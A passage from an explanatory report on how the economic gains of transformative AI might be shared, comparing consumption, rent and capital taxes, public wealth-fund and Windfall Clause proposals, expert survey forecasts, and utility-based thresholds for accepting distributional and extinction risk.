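| Wages become unimportant, but people still do most of the consuming | Irrelevant | Main source | Supporting |
| AI systems both produce and use up most resources | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Main source |

#### Taxing consumption

A consumption tax applies to everything people buy, whether they pay for it from wages, dividends or old savings. Suppose a country introduces a permanent 25% tax on purchases. A woman with $1 million in savings can then buy goods worth only $800,000 before tax. She loses the same fifth of her purchasing power whether she spends the money today or in 30 years, so the tax gives her no reason to save less. By contrast, a 40% tax on investment returns cuts a 5% return to 3%, which leaves her with 44% less after 30 years than she would have without the tax.

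Whether a consumption tax hurts the poor depends on how the government uses the revenue. The poor spend a larger share of their income, so the tax alone takes a larger share from them, but payments funded by the tax can more than make up for this. In the opening example, suppose wage earners are 90% of the population and spend all their income, while the owners invest 250 and consume 200. A 25% tax raises 62.5. If the government divides this equally among everyone, wage earners as a group receive about 56 in addition to their 50 in wages. After paying the tax, they can buy 85 worth of goods, compared with 60 before AI. The owners' consumption falls to 165, and their investment does not change.

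In practice some people would evade the tax or grow their own food to avoid it. Korinek and Lockwood think a tax on capital income could then supplement it, especially where inequality is high. Trammell and Patel's objection that ownership could become completely concentrated also still applies.

#### Taxing exceptional profits

Korinek and Lockwood distinguish the normal return on capital, which investors need before they will invest, from rents, which are profits beyond that. If a company would have built a data centre for a 10% return but earns 40% because it has no competitors, the extra 30 percentage points are rent. In principle, a government can tax rents heavily without discouraging investment.

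Windfalls are hard to recognise. Suppose investors put $1 billion into each of ten AI companies. Nine fail and one returns $15 billion. The winner appears to have made a $14 billion windfall, but the investors' profit on all ten is $5 billion. An 80% tax on the winner's profit would leave them with $3.8 billion of the $10 billion they put in. Had they expected this, they would not have invested. If the government also refunded 80% of the losses on the other nine, they would still come out $1 billion ahead, but few governments would want to send refunds to failed AI companies.

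#### Taxing AI capital directly

Consumption taxes raise little revenue if hardly anyone consumes the output. This could happen if a few owners already have everything they want and reinvest nearly all their profits in more data centres and robots. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's problem to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow.

In a simple model, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at about 4%. If the capital would otherwise have grown from $100 to $120 in a year, the government takes 4% of the $120, or $4.80, and leaves $115.20. Under another plausible assumption about how willing people are to wait, the best rate is about 11%, because a society that will soon be much richer has less reason to postpone its gains.

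This sequence also helps to sort proposals for "AI taxes". A tax on a household's chatbot subscription is a consumption tax and suits the middle stage. A tax on chips or robots raises the cost of production, so Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save it for the last stage. A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, can be either kind. It is a consumption tax when a family pays it, but it raises the cost of treatment when a hospital does.

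### Which remedies reduce inequality most

Growiec and colleagues assume that production needs physical machines and people or AI to direct them. Once AI can do all the directing, that work is no longer scarce, because companies can copy software almost without limit. Chips and robots then limit production. For example, a program that can run a thousand warehouses earns little if there are robots for only ten. The owners of chips and robots eventually receive nearly all income.

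They use this framework to compare the long-run effects of each policy under full automation. In every case except UBC, the government pays out the revenue as a UBI.

| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income |
|---|---|---|
| UBC | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital, including chips and robots | Unchanged | Lower |
| Permits to build chips and robots | Unchanged | Lower |
| Tax on land or energy | Unchanged | Lower, but the effect is weaker or less certain |
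| Tax on consumption | Unchanged | Lower, but the effect is weaker or less certain |
| Tax on AI services or tokens | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The token tax ranks last because its base shrinks. At first it could reduce inequality even more than a capital tax, since ownership of AI is more concentrated than ownership of other capital. But if the price of AI services falls by 90% while people use twice as much, a tax set as a percentage of the price brings in 80% less.

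In principle, a capital tax can give people the same incomes as UBC, but Growiec and colleagues expect UBC to work better because owners who face a tax have reason to hide their wealth, move it abroad, or lobby for a UBI that grows more slowly than profits. UBC dividends rise automatically with the capital. Larsen and colleagues propose that countries limit the total production of robots and computing power, sell permits to the highest bidders, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would have to pay before they built anything, which would make the charge harder to evade.

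This order differs from Korinek and Lockwood's mainly because the two teams ask different questions. Growiec and colleagues ask which policy narrows the gap between rich and poor, and their framework leaves out most of the ways people might respond to a tax, such as investing less. Korinek and Lockwood look for the tax that redistributes with the least damage to growth. An assessor who mainly wants to raise the median household's income could therefore prefer a consumption tax during the transition, even though it ranks low in the table. Someone who worries more about concentrated power has good reason to prefer UBC.

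#### When foreigners own the AI

Growiec and colleagues also show that inequality figures can mislead when foreigners own a country's AI. Suppose a country produces 100, of which 40 goes to the owners of AI and its hardware. If those owners are a few local families, the country is very unequal. If they are foreigners, the 40 goes abroad and inequality among residents is lower, but the typical household is no richer and the government has less to redistribute.

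Such a country gains little by dividing up its own companies' shares. It can charge sales tax on the foreign AI services its residents buy, but residents would probably pay much of that tax through higher prices. To receive a substantial part of the profits, it would have to own shares in foreign companies or persuade richer countries to pay.

### Capital flight and investment

Capital may leave a country that taxes it. If a data centre earns 10% a year at home and would earn 8% abroad, its owner gains by building abroad once the home tax exceeds 20% of the return. An agreement between countries would help, but each could gain by staying out and attracting the data centres.

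Governments can also tax things that do not move abroad. A company that relocates to Singapore still sells to Americans, so one UBC plan that Growiec and colleagues describe would base each company's contribution on its domestic sales. Land cannot move either. If land and other natural resources earn 5% of output, their owners receive 25 in the opening example. Taxing half of that would raise 12.5, which is enough to restore wage earners' old income but far too little to restore their old share.

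In theory, a surprise tax on capital does the least harm, because it can't discourage investments that have already been made. Korinek and Lockwood consider this impractical, since investors would expect the government to do it again. They prefer that governments invest tax revenue in shares early, as insurance against the loss of wages.

### Proposals on the table

#### Senator Sanders's 50% stake

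Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. It would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, chips, large models or advanced robots. Each would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the public owned half of the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, which would halve existing shareholders' stakes. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business.

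A commission of seven people would manage the shares and place representatives on the companies' boards. The fund could spend 5% of its value each year on direct payments, health care, education and housing. Sanders estimates the fund would be worth $7 trillion, so it could spend $350 billion a year, or just over $1,000 per person. In the opening example, a worker on $60,000 loses $10,000 a year, so the fund would have to grow tenfold to replace that loss.

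The main objection is that the shares would pay too little cash. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, points out that technology companies reinvest their profits, and that a 5% payout is about ten times what their shares typically pay. At 0.5%, each American would receive around $100. The bill would not require the fund to sell shares to make up the difference, and selling them would give up the public's votes. If the companies raised their dividends to 5% instead, they would have to pay the other shareholders too, so paying the public $350 billion would cost them $700 billion in total. Cameron also expects the shares to lose value once the government owns half of each company and intends to slow it down.

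A supporter could reply that shares are valuable only because investors expect the profits to reach them eventually. The fund could leave its money in the companies while they grow, and the government could support people from ordinary taxes until then. This reply is sound for the long run, but it means giving up the early $1,000 payments. Sanders also wants the public to be able to slow AI down to protect safety and workers. Slowing it down may be worth some lost income, but the $7 trillion estimate does not account for that loss.

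A further problem is that the tax would not surprise investors in start-ups, who would know that the government would take half of the company if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. The payments are also less secure than the word "dividend" suggests, because Congress would decide each year how to spend the money, as Alaska's legislature does.

The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee. In June it had no official cosponsors, according to Fortune (2026), and Roll Call (2026) called it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. But some Republicans like the idea of public ownership. President Trump has proposed that the government take stakes in AI companies, but has not said how large. Fortune reports that his commerce secretary favours a wealth fund, while his treasury secretary would rather put the shares into "Trump Accounts", which are investment accounts for children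 and so a small version of UBC.

#### OpenAI's public wealth fund

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. AI companies would provide part of the initial money, and the fund would invest in a wide range of businesses. OpenAI also suggests taxing wages less and relying more on taxes on corporate income, capital gains and automated labour.

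OpenAI calls these ideas "early and exploratory", and they don't specify tax rates or how much the companies would contribute. According to Cameron, OpenAI later suggested that it and other large AI companies each give the government 5% of their shares, but another report said that Altman had privately rejected the plan. If the companies covered by the Sanders bill all gave 5% of their shares instead of 50%, a 5% payout would be about $100 per person.

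In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) regards the document as advertising by a company preparing to go public. Zuckerman raises the more serious worry that a fund could protect AI companies from regulation and competition, because a government that depends on their dividends loses money whenever it restricts them.

Norway is a partial counterexample to Zuckerman's argument. Its government owns about two thirds of the oil company Equinor and still taxes and regulates the industry strictly. But Norway had strong institutions before it had oil, and giving up a 5% stake might win the companies a lot of goodwill for very little money. A public fund could still be a good idea even though OpenAI has an interest in the outcome, but nobody can tell whether it would pay people $10 a year or $10,000 without knowing the contribution rate.

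#### Amodei's graduated response

The framework that Amodei's company, Anthropic, published with his June 2026 essay proposes different policies for different levels of unemployment. At about 5%, the government would pay for training and wage insurance, reward firms that keep their staff, and let more people open investment accounts, which could hold stakes in AI companies as well as index funds. At 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance and might encourage firms to replace workers more gradually. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, it would consider a basic income, a wealth fund or shared ownership, paid for by new taxes.

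Wage insurance makes up part of the loss when someone has to take a worse-paid job. If it covered half, a bookkeeper whose salary fell from $60,000 to $45,000 would receive $7,500 a year. Wage insurance addresses the harm of the transition more directly than a share fund that pays out decades later. Amodei accepts that such policies may be inefficient, but expects the productivity gains from AI to offset the cost.

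Unemployment can be a poor trigger, however. It leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and it can stay low while pay falls. Anthropic recognises this and says governments should also watch wages, labour force participation and labour's share of income. That is sensible, but without a fixed rule, a government with several indicators could pick whichever one justifies waiting. An automatic rule, such as extending unemployment benefits whenever the typical job search exceeds six months, would be harder to postpone.

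Amodei is also vague about funding. He mentions higher capital gains taxes, but people in the US owe these only when they sell an asset. A founder whose shares rise from $1 billion to $10 billion owes nothing while she keeps them, and under current law her heirs can sell them without paying tax on that gain. Unless Congress also changed those rules, a higher rate would raise much less than it seems.

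None of the framework is law. Anthropic has committed $350 million of its own money, which may improve the evidence but amounts to only about $1 per American. Of this, $200 million will fund policy research and $150 million will fund a fellowship programme for people early in their careers.

#### The Windfall Clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits on a scale that no company has ever earned, such as more than 1% of the world's output. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so if a company promised 20% of everything above that level, the promise would take effect at profits of $1.2 trillion. A company that made $2.2 trillion in profit would give away $200 billion, about $24 for each person on Earth.

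Companies can agree to the clause cheaply while such profits still seem remote, and the money could go to people in every country, which no national tax is likely to do. One objection is that a company may abandon a voluntary promise once it becomes expensive. Supporters of the clause reply that a company can sign a binding contract that courts would enforce.

No leading AI company is known to have adopted the Windfall Clause. The closest equivalent was OpenAI's cap on investors' profits, introduced in 2019, which would have sent everything above the cap to its non-profit parent. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025 and instead gave the non-profit about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The non-profit may gain from this exchange if profits stay below the old cap, but it gave up most of the gains in the extreme case the clause was meant for.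 In May 2026 the non-profit committed $250 million to help workers and communities cope with disruption and to test ways of sharing AI's gains, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026).

Korinek and Lockwood list windfall clauses, alongside wealth funds and UBC, among the measures to take before wages collapse. That is reasonable if the clause is a contract that states a percentage and gives someone the right to sue. An assessor should give much less weight to a promise that the company can change on its own.

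### Errors in the arithmetic

A UBI costs taxpayers less than its total budget because they receive payments too, though critics often quote the total as if taxpayers lost all of it. Suppose wage earners are 90% of the population and the owners who pay the tax are the other 10%. A government that pays everyone equally has to spend 278 to get 250 to wage earners. The other 28 goes back to the owners, so their net cost is 250, the same as if the government had paid only wage earners.

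Supporters of public ownership can make the opposite mistake and count the same profits twice. Suppose the state owns half of a company that earns 100 and pays a 20% profit tax. If the company pays out all its after-tax profits, the state collects 20 in tax and 40 in dividends. Raising the tax to 40% doubles the tax revenue but cuts the state's dividends to 30, so the state gains only 10. A plan that combines the Sanders stake with higher taxes on the same companies will therefore raise less than the two estimates added together.

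## Putting a probability on the risk

A single figure for distributional risk, such as 10%, is hard to check or argue with. An assessor can make it easier to discuss by breaking the risk into three steps. First, transformative AI arrives within a stated period. Second, most people's market income, meaning what they receive from work and property before taxes and benefits, falls below what it would have been without AI. Third, too little of the gains is shared to make up the loss.

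risk = chance of arrival × chance that market income falls, given arrival × chance that sharing is inadequate, given both

The last factor is the chance that sharing fails given that AI has already cut most people's income. This may differ greatly from the chance that it would fail today.

### Two assessors

The table compares a sceptic with a pessimist. Their inputs are illustrations, not estimates.

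| | Sceptic | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives | 0.14 | 0.8 |
| Most people's market income then falls | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sharing is inadequate | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Risk | about 2% | 24% |

The pessimist's risk is about 14 times the sceptic's, and most of the gap comes from the chance of arrival. If the sceptic accepted the pessimist's 0.8 chance of arrival and changed nothing else, the sceptic's risk would rise to almost 10%. If the sceptic instead accepted the pessimist's other two figures, it would rise to only 4%.

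The sceptic and the pessimist may not disagree about AI, because neither has named a date. The sceptic's 0.14 matches the average chance that economists gave to very rapid progress by 2030 in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The pessimist's 0.8 matches an answer about the whole century in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on LEAP, a standing panel of AI experts and other forecasters. The table shows how much the answer depends on the event and the date.

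| Event | By | Experts' answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Rapid" is the best description of AI progress | 2030 | 14% (economists) |
| AI matters at least as much as agriculture did | 2040 | 35% |
| Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2039 | about 20% |
| The same | 2050 | about 40% |
| The same | 2100 | 80% |

AGI here means AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The 20% and 40% are rough because they combine the typical expert's 80% with that expert's guess about the date. If the sceptic and the pessimist both used 40% for 2050, their risk estimates would be about 5% and 12%, and the gap between them would shrink from 14-fold to 2.5-fold.

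### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues ran the most detailed survey on the later steps of the chain. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the American public. Respondents took eight hours on average. They first forecast how the US economy would develop, and then how it would develop if AI progress by 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid.

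In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers and paralegals, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person, but companies don't have to have adopted it yet. AI experts gave this scenario a 16% chance, superforecasters 13% and the public 18%. Respondents were judging which scenario experts would say best matched what happened, so these figures include futures that fall somewhat short of the full description.

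The table gives the economists' median forecasts for 2050. The latest figures date from 2023 to 2025, and incomes are adjusted for inflation.

| | Latest | Slow AI | Overall forecast | Rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median household income | $80,610 | $91,864 | $93,175 | $100,000 |
| Labour share (businesses outside farming) | 55.5% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Top tenth's share of wealth | 71.2% | 73.1% | 75% | 80% |
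| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 59.2% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2% | 2.5% | 3.5% |

Income and the labour share affect most people most directly, and they move in opposite directions in the rapid scenario. Workers receive a smaller share of output, but the typical household is 24% richer than in 2023 and 9% richer than it would be with slow AI. The median economist therefore expects rapid progress to help most people, judged by absolute income.

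In the rapid scenario, US output in 2050 would be $54.7 trillion, 25% higher than in the economists' overall forecast, but median income would be only 7% higher. The typical household would therefore gain about 29% of what it would have gained if its income had risen in proportion to output. If people count as shut out when they receive less than a quarter of that proportional gain, the typical household would narrowly avoid being shut out, but it would not if the cut-off were a third.

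In the rapid scenario, economists expect labour force participation to fall to 55%. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI and most of the rest to an ageing population. Participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. The richest tenth of Americans last held 80% of the country's wealth in the late 1930s.

AI experts are more pessimistic than economists about the rapid scenario. They expect a labour share of 40%, unemployment of 8% and a median income of $95,000. That income is still about 6% higher than the $90,000 they expect with slow AI, but the economists' forecasts imply a gain of 9%.

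#### Why the forecasts are so moderate

Machines could surpass people at most tasks while the economy grows by only 3.5% a year. Economists' most common explanation was that new technology spreads slowly, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars, and shortages of chips and energy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, reports that the fifth of respondents who expected the fastest growth were more likely to predict scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh such obstacles.

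Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little change by 2030, but a weaker one for 2050, because firms would by then have had 20 years to adopt machines that were already as cheap and reliable as people. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages collapse once machines can do every task, which is more complete automation than in the rapid scenario. The survey therefore doesn't refute the simulations, and its 45% labour share is a poor guide to what would happen under full automation.

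#### Where experts disagree

In the example of the sceptic and the pessimist, the chance that advanced AI arrives explains most of the gap. But among real experts, Karger and colleagues found that AI's economic effects explained far more of the variation in forecasts than the pace of AI progress did. For median household income in 2050, the difference between rapid and slower progress explained only about 0.1% of the variation among economists and AI experts combined. About two thirds came from each expert's own uncertainty, and a third from disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to incomes.

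An assessor who spends far more time refining the estimated date of AGI than examining the other two factors is therefore probably working on the wrong part of the problem.

#### How far to trust the sample

The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and only about 3% completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of famous economists, such as Nobel prize winners, that the team had tried to recruit. The economists who took part were also younger and more often European than those invited, so the team gave more weight to the under-represented groups. This made little difference to most results, but it cannot correct for the possibility that people who spend eight hours on a survey about AI may think about it differently from those who decline.

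### Which policies respondents supported

Respondents also assessed six policies. Four of them would support people directly.

| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour | Economists' forecast for participation in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining worth up to $25,000 a year for two years | 72% | 79% | Up 0.5 to 1 point |
| Unemployment benefits of 75% of former pay for 18 months | 62% | 64% | No change |
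| UBI of $1,000 a month, paid for by a 15% sales tax | 37% | 48% | Down 2 points |
| A guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | 14% | 57% | Up 1 to 2 points |

The other two were a tax on heavy users of electricity for AI and a "Manhattan Project" that would spend 0.4% of GDP a year on accelerating AI. Economists expected the Manhattan Project to raise growth the most, by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

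Economists clearly prefer targeted help, while the public is more open to broad guarantees. But the researchers asked how each policy would affect growth and labour force participation, not the typical household's income. A UBI would lower participation because some people would stop looking for work, but that would matter less once machines could do the work. Respondents also stated their support without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, so the economists' 37% support for a UBI does not show how many would favour one if wages collapsed.

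The answers are little evidence of whether sharing would be adequate in the long run. Economists gave a UBI and a job guarantee less than a 1% chance of becoming law by the end of 2026, but some respondents thought a UBI would be inevitable if AI progress were rapid.

### Other countries and political power

Karger and colleagues asked only about the US and did not ask who would hold political power. A reader in Kenya or Vietnam cannot use the income forecasts, and a reader who considers a permanent loss of political influence catastrophic will find no estimate of how likely it is.

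The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a LEAP survey from June and July 2026 that covers other countries. The median expert expects rapid AI progress to raise growth in advanced economies to 5% a year in 2050, from about 2% over the past two decades. Developing economies, which grew by 4.4% in 2025, would grow by about 6%. They would still be catching up, but their growth lead would shrink from more than two percentage points to about one. Some respondents feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off poorer countries' usual route out of poverty.

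The same experts expected large benefits that income figures don't measure. With rapid progress, they forecast 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050, compared with 1.65 million if progress is slow. But many doubted that the gains would be evenly distributed, and they expected average life satisfaction worldwide to barely change. These forecasts are averages for groups of countries or for the whole world, so they cannot show whether most people in any one country would gain.

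On political power, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a LEAP survey question about the chance of the ten largest economies becoming authoritarian. This is closer to what an assessor needs, though a government could keep holding elections and still ignore most voters.

In February 2026, LEAP panellists answered a shortened version of the main survey. In the rapid scenario, the median economist again expected the top tenth to own 80% of American wealth by 2050, while the median computer scientist expected about 85%. The computer scientists also expected participation to fall to 50%. They are closest to the technology but have no special expertise in how economies adjust.

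### Is 14% still a sensible figure?

Some of the answers behind the 14% are more than a year old, and AI has since advanced faster than forecasters expected. In April 2026, on a benchmark run by the evaluator METR, the best models had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. The median LEAP expert predicted that this task length would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

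LEAP experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 raised their estimates of AI's importance by 2040, and the superforecasters raised theirs more. In the main survey, the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 10% chance (the mean was 14%, pulled up by a few high answers). In the February survey, the median was 20%, but the two samples differ, so not all of that increase comes from economists changing their minds.

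Robots are the main reason not to set the probability much higher. The rapid scenario needs machines that can work in any home or factory, and humanoid robots are only just entering production. Suppose an assessor gives the cognitive half of the scenario a 60% chance by 2030, and the physical half a 40% chance if the cognitive half happens. The chance of both is then 24%. These inputs are again illustrative, but they show how someone can be impressed by recent progress and still doubt the full scenario.

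For distributional risk, the 60% may matter more than the 24%, because an accountant can lose her income to software alone. A definition of transformative AI that requires robots would leave out much of the danger to office workers.

### How the calculation goes wrong

#### Multiplying factors that are not independent

The pessimist thinks there is a 60% chance that wages fall and a 50% chance that sharing fails. Suppose these are averages over two equally likely worlds. In one, automation is fast, wages have a 90% chance of falling, and sharing has an 80% chance of failing because people have lost their bargaining power. In the other, automation is slow and the chances are 30% and 20%. The chance that both go wrong is then 39%, whereas multiplying the averages gives 30%. With an 80% chance of arrival, the risk is 31% instead of 24%.

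The error can also go in the opposite direction. In Windows on Theory, Barak argues that an underclass could not be permanent in a country that stayed democratic, because widespread economic pain would force the government to respond. If the probability that sharing failed were 20% in the fast world and 80% in the slow one, where fewer voters were angry, the averages would be the same but the risk would be 17%. The argument depends on the country staying democratic, which AI could make less likely. An assessor should therefore estimate the last factor by imagining a country where wages have already fallen and asking who would still have the power to demand a share.

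#### Missing routes outside the chain

The sceptic's chain leaves out the 86% of futures in which transformative AI does not arrive. If mediocre automation left most people worse off in 5% of those, that would add 4.3 percentage points to the risk, more than twice the sceptic's original estimate. Most people could also end up worse off without the chain's middle step, if wages held up but rents rose faster, or if a small group took control of a country whose people were still well paid.

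Barak guesses that if AGI turns out badly, it will most likely be a "hot mess", in which many problems combine and no single cause stands out. A three-step chain is poorly suited to such an outcome. One remedy is to list the other routes separately, give each a rough probability, and count futures that fit several routes only once.

#### Treating a median forecast as the risk

The economists' $100,000 is the median of a wide range, so on its own it doesn't show the risk that the typical household ends up poorer. Their combined forecasts for the rapid scenario have a standard deviation of about $21,500. A bell curve with that centre and spread gives the typical household about an 18% chance of being poorer in 2050 than in 2023. At least a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of this at 50% or more in the rapid scenario.

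But the 18% includes risks that exist without AI, such as recessions, wars and bad policy. The same rough method gives about 20% for slower progress, where incomes vary less but are also lower on average. The risk from AI is how much it adds to the danger, and the economists' forecasts imply that rapid progress adds almost nothing. That is reassuring only to the extent that they are right about how wages respond to very capable machines, which is where experts disagree most.

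#### Mistaking concern for probability

In the spring 2026 LEAP survey, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters. These percentages don't measure how likely people think a bad outcome is. The rest of the public includes people who expect no clear effect, and the question covered far more than income. Everyone in a country could worry about losing out to AI while putting the chance at 10%, just as nearly every homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire.

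People who worry more about AI in general may not expect worse results on a particular measure. In the main survey, the public thought the rapid scenario was more likely than economists did, but expected participation in that scenario to fall only to about 58%, compared with the economists' 55%. To find out how likely people think a loss is, researchers have to specify the loss and the date and ask for a probability.

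## Weighing the risk against the promised abundance

Whether a 24% chance of a bad outcome is too high depends on how much people could gain, how much they could lose, and how they weigh one against the other. Someone who expects to own data centres will answer differently from someone who expects to lose her job, so it helps to ask what people would choose if they did not know which of the two they would be.

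### A choice behind the veil of ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls called this condition a veil of ignorance. It stops people from approving a gamble just because others would bear the losses. In a simple version of the gamble, AI either multiplies the typical household's income by ten or halves it, and people have to decide how high a chance of halving they should accept.

The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. Economists measure this with relative risk aversion, written γ. If γ is 0, an extra dollar is worth the same at any income. If it is 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much. The highest acceptable chance of the bad outcome is

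gain in well-being ÷ (gain + loss)

When γ is 2, well-being equals a constant minus 1 ÷ income. With today's income set at 1, a tenfold rise adds 0.9 and a halving subtracts 1, so the highest acceptable chance of a halving is 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or 47%. The table repeats the calculation for other prizes, keeping a halving as the bad outcome.

| Typical income in the good outcome | γ = 0 | γ = 1 (logarithmic) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
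|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| Rises tenfold | 95% | 77% | 47% | 25% |
| Rises 100-fold | 99.5% | 87% | 50% | 25% |

A larger promised gain barely raises the risk that risk-averse people would accept. When γ is 2, even unlimited income would add only as much well-being as halving income would take away, so the acceptable chance of a halving can never exceed 50%. When γ is 3, halving income would take away three times as much well-being as unlimited income would add, so the limit is 25%. Someone with these preferences has little reason to accept a bigger risk if a company promises 100-fold abundance instead of tenfold.

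The size of the loss matters much more. If the bad outcome cut income to a tenth instead of a half, the highest acceptable risk of that outcome, in return for a chance at a tenfold income, would fall from 47% to 9% when γ is 2, and from 25% to 1% when γ is 3. If a guarantee limited the loss to a fifth of income, the acceptable risk would be 78% when γ is 2 and 64% when γ is 3.

These thresholds apply to the risk given that transformative AI arrives, but the pessimist's 24% and the sceptic's 2% include futures in which it never does. If it does arrive, their figures rise to 30% and 12%. If every bad outcome were a halving, the sceptic should accept the gamble for a tenfold prize in every column of the table, and the pessimist in every column but the last. But economists expect rapid AI progress to make the typical American household only about 9% richer in 2050 than slow progress would. For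 a 9% prize, the thresholds are about 11%, 8% and 5% for γ of 1, 2 and 3. The sceptic's 12% is above all three, so even the sceptic should refuse.

Prioritarianism lowers the thresholds for a different reason. Risk aversion here describes how much an extra dollar adds to a person's well-being. Prioritarians also give a gain in well-being more moral weight when it goes to someone who is worse off. If well-being follows the logarithm of income, the threshold for a tenfold prize is 77%. A prioritarian who halves the weight of a gain in well-being each time the recipient's income doubles would set the threshold at 47%, the same as for γ of 2.

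Rawls rejected this kind of averaging. He thought people behind the veil should choose the arrangement that is best for whoever ends up worst off. Under that rule, even a small chance of a halving could justify rejecting the gamble, however large the prize, unless doing without AI would leave some people poorer still.

#### What a test by mean income misses

Mean income rose fivefold in the first 100-household country, so an assessor who looked only at the mean would approve of AI even if that outcome were certain.

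Behind the veil, a person has a 90% chance of being in a household whose income falls from $60,000 to $40,000, and a 10% chance of being in one whose income rises from $460,000 to $4.64 million. With logarithmic utility, the expected change in well-being is

0.9 × ln(40 ÷ 60) + 0.1 × ln(4,640 ÷ 460) = −0.13

That is as bad as cutting every household's income by an eighth. Logarithmic utility is the least cautious of the three risk-averse assumptions in the table, but even under it, an outcome with a 400% gain in mean income counts as a loss.

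### Growth against the risk of extinction

Charles Jones, the economist behind the weak-link argument, used this method in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) to ask how much risk of human extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth.

In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but also has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and society must decide how long to run it. Jones values a year of life in the US at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra goods. At these rates of growth and risk, running AI is worthwhile until the ratio reaches ten (10% growth divided by 1% risk).

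With logarithmic utility, consumption has to rise 55-fold before the ratio reaches ten. That takes 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. When γ is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. When γ is 3, they should stop after less than two and a half years. If the extinction risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, they should never start, even with logarithmic utility, because 10 ÷ 2 is less than six.

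In Jones's second model, people face a one-time risk of extinction when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking.

| What AI brings if it goes well | γ = 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
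| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, unlimited wealth hardly changes the decision, just as it hardly did behind the veil, but longer lives change it a great deal. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and extra years of life do not lose value the way extra goods do. For most people, the best argument for taking large risks with AI is therefore the prospect of better medicine rather than greater wealth.

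Jones warns that these results are neither predictive nor prescriptive, according to *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR). He also worries that the people designing AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Jones (2025) makes a similar remark in a set of slides, next to the finding that people with logarithmic utility would accept a 33% risk of extinction.

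#### What a single representative person leaves out

Jones's calculations assume that everyone consumes the average amount. He separately concludes that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble, because an extra $1,000 is worth more to them, but that follows only if they would receive the money.

A small change to his second model shows how much this matters. Suppose γ is 2 and only a tenth of people get the 10% growth, while everyone else stays at 2%. Someone who does not know which group they will be in should then accept an extinction risk of only 0.5%, instead of 4.9%. If the other nine tenths also lose 7% of their income, the expected gain disappears, and AI is not worth any risk of extinction. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a modest loss for most people can cancel out a huge gain for a few.

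Jones acknowledges other omissions. His method treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many people would consider the risk of extinction worse. It also leaves out the option of pausing while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024) added that option in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, which summarizes and extends Jones's work. In August 2025, Houlden corrected an error in his code and found that pausing for a time was best in some cases.

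### Bostrom's case for speed

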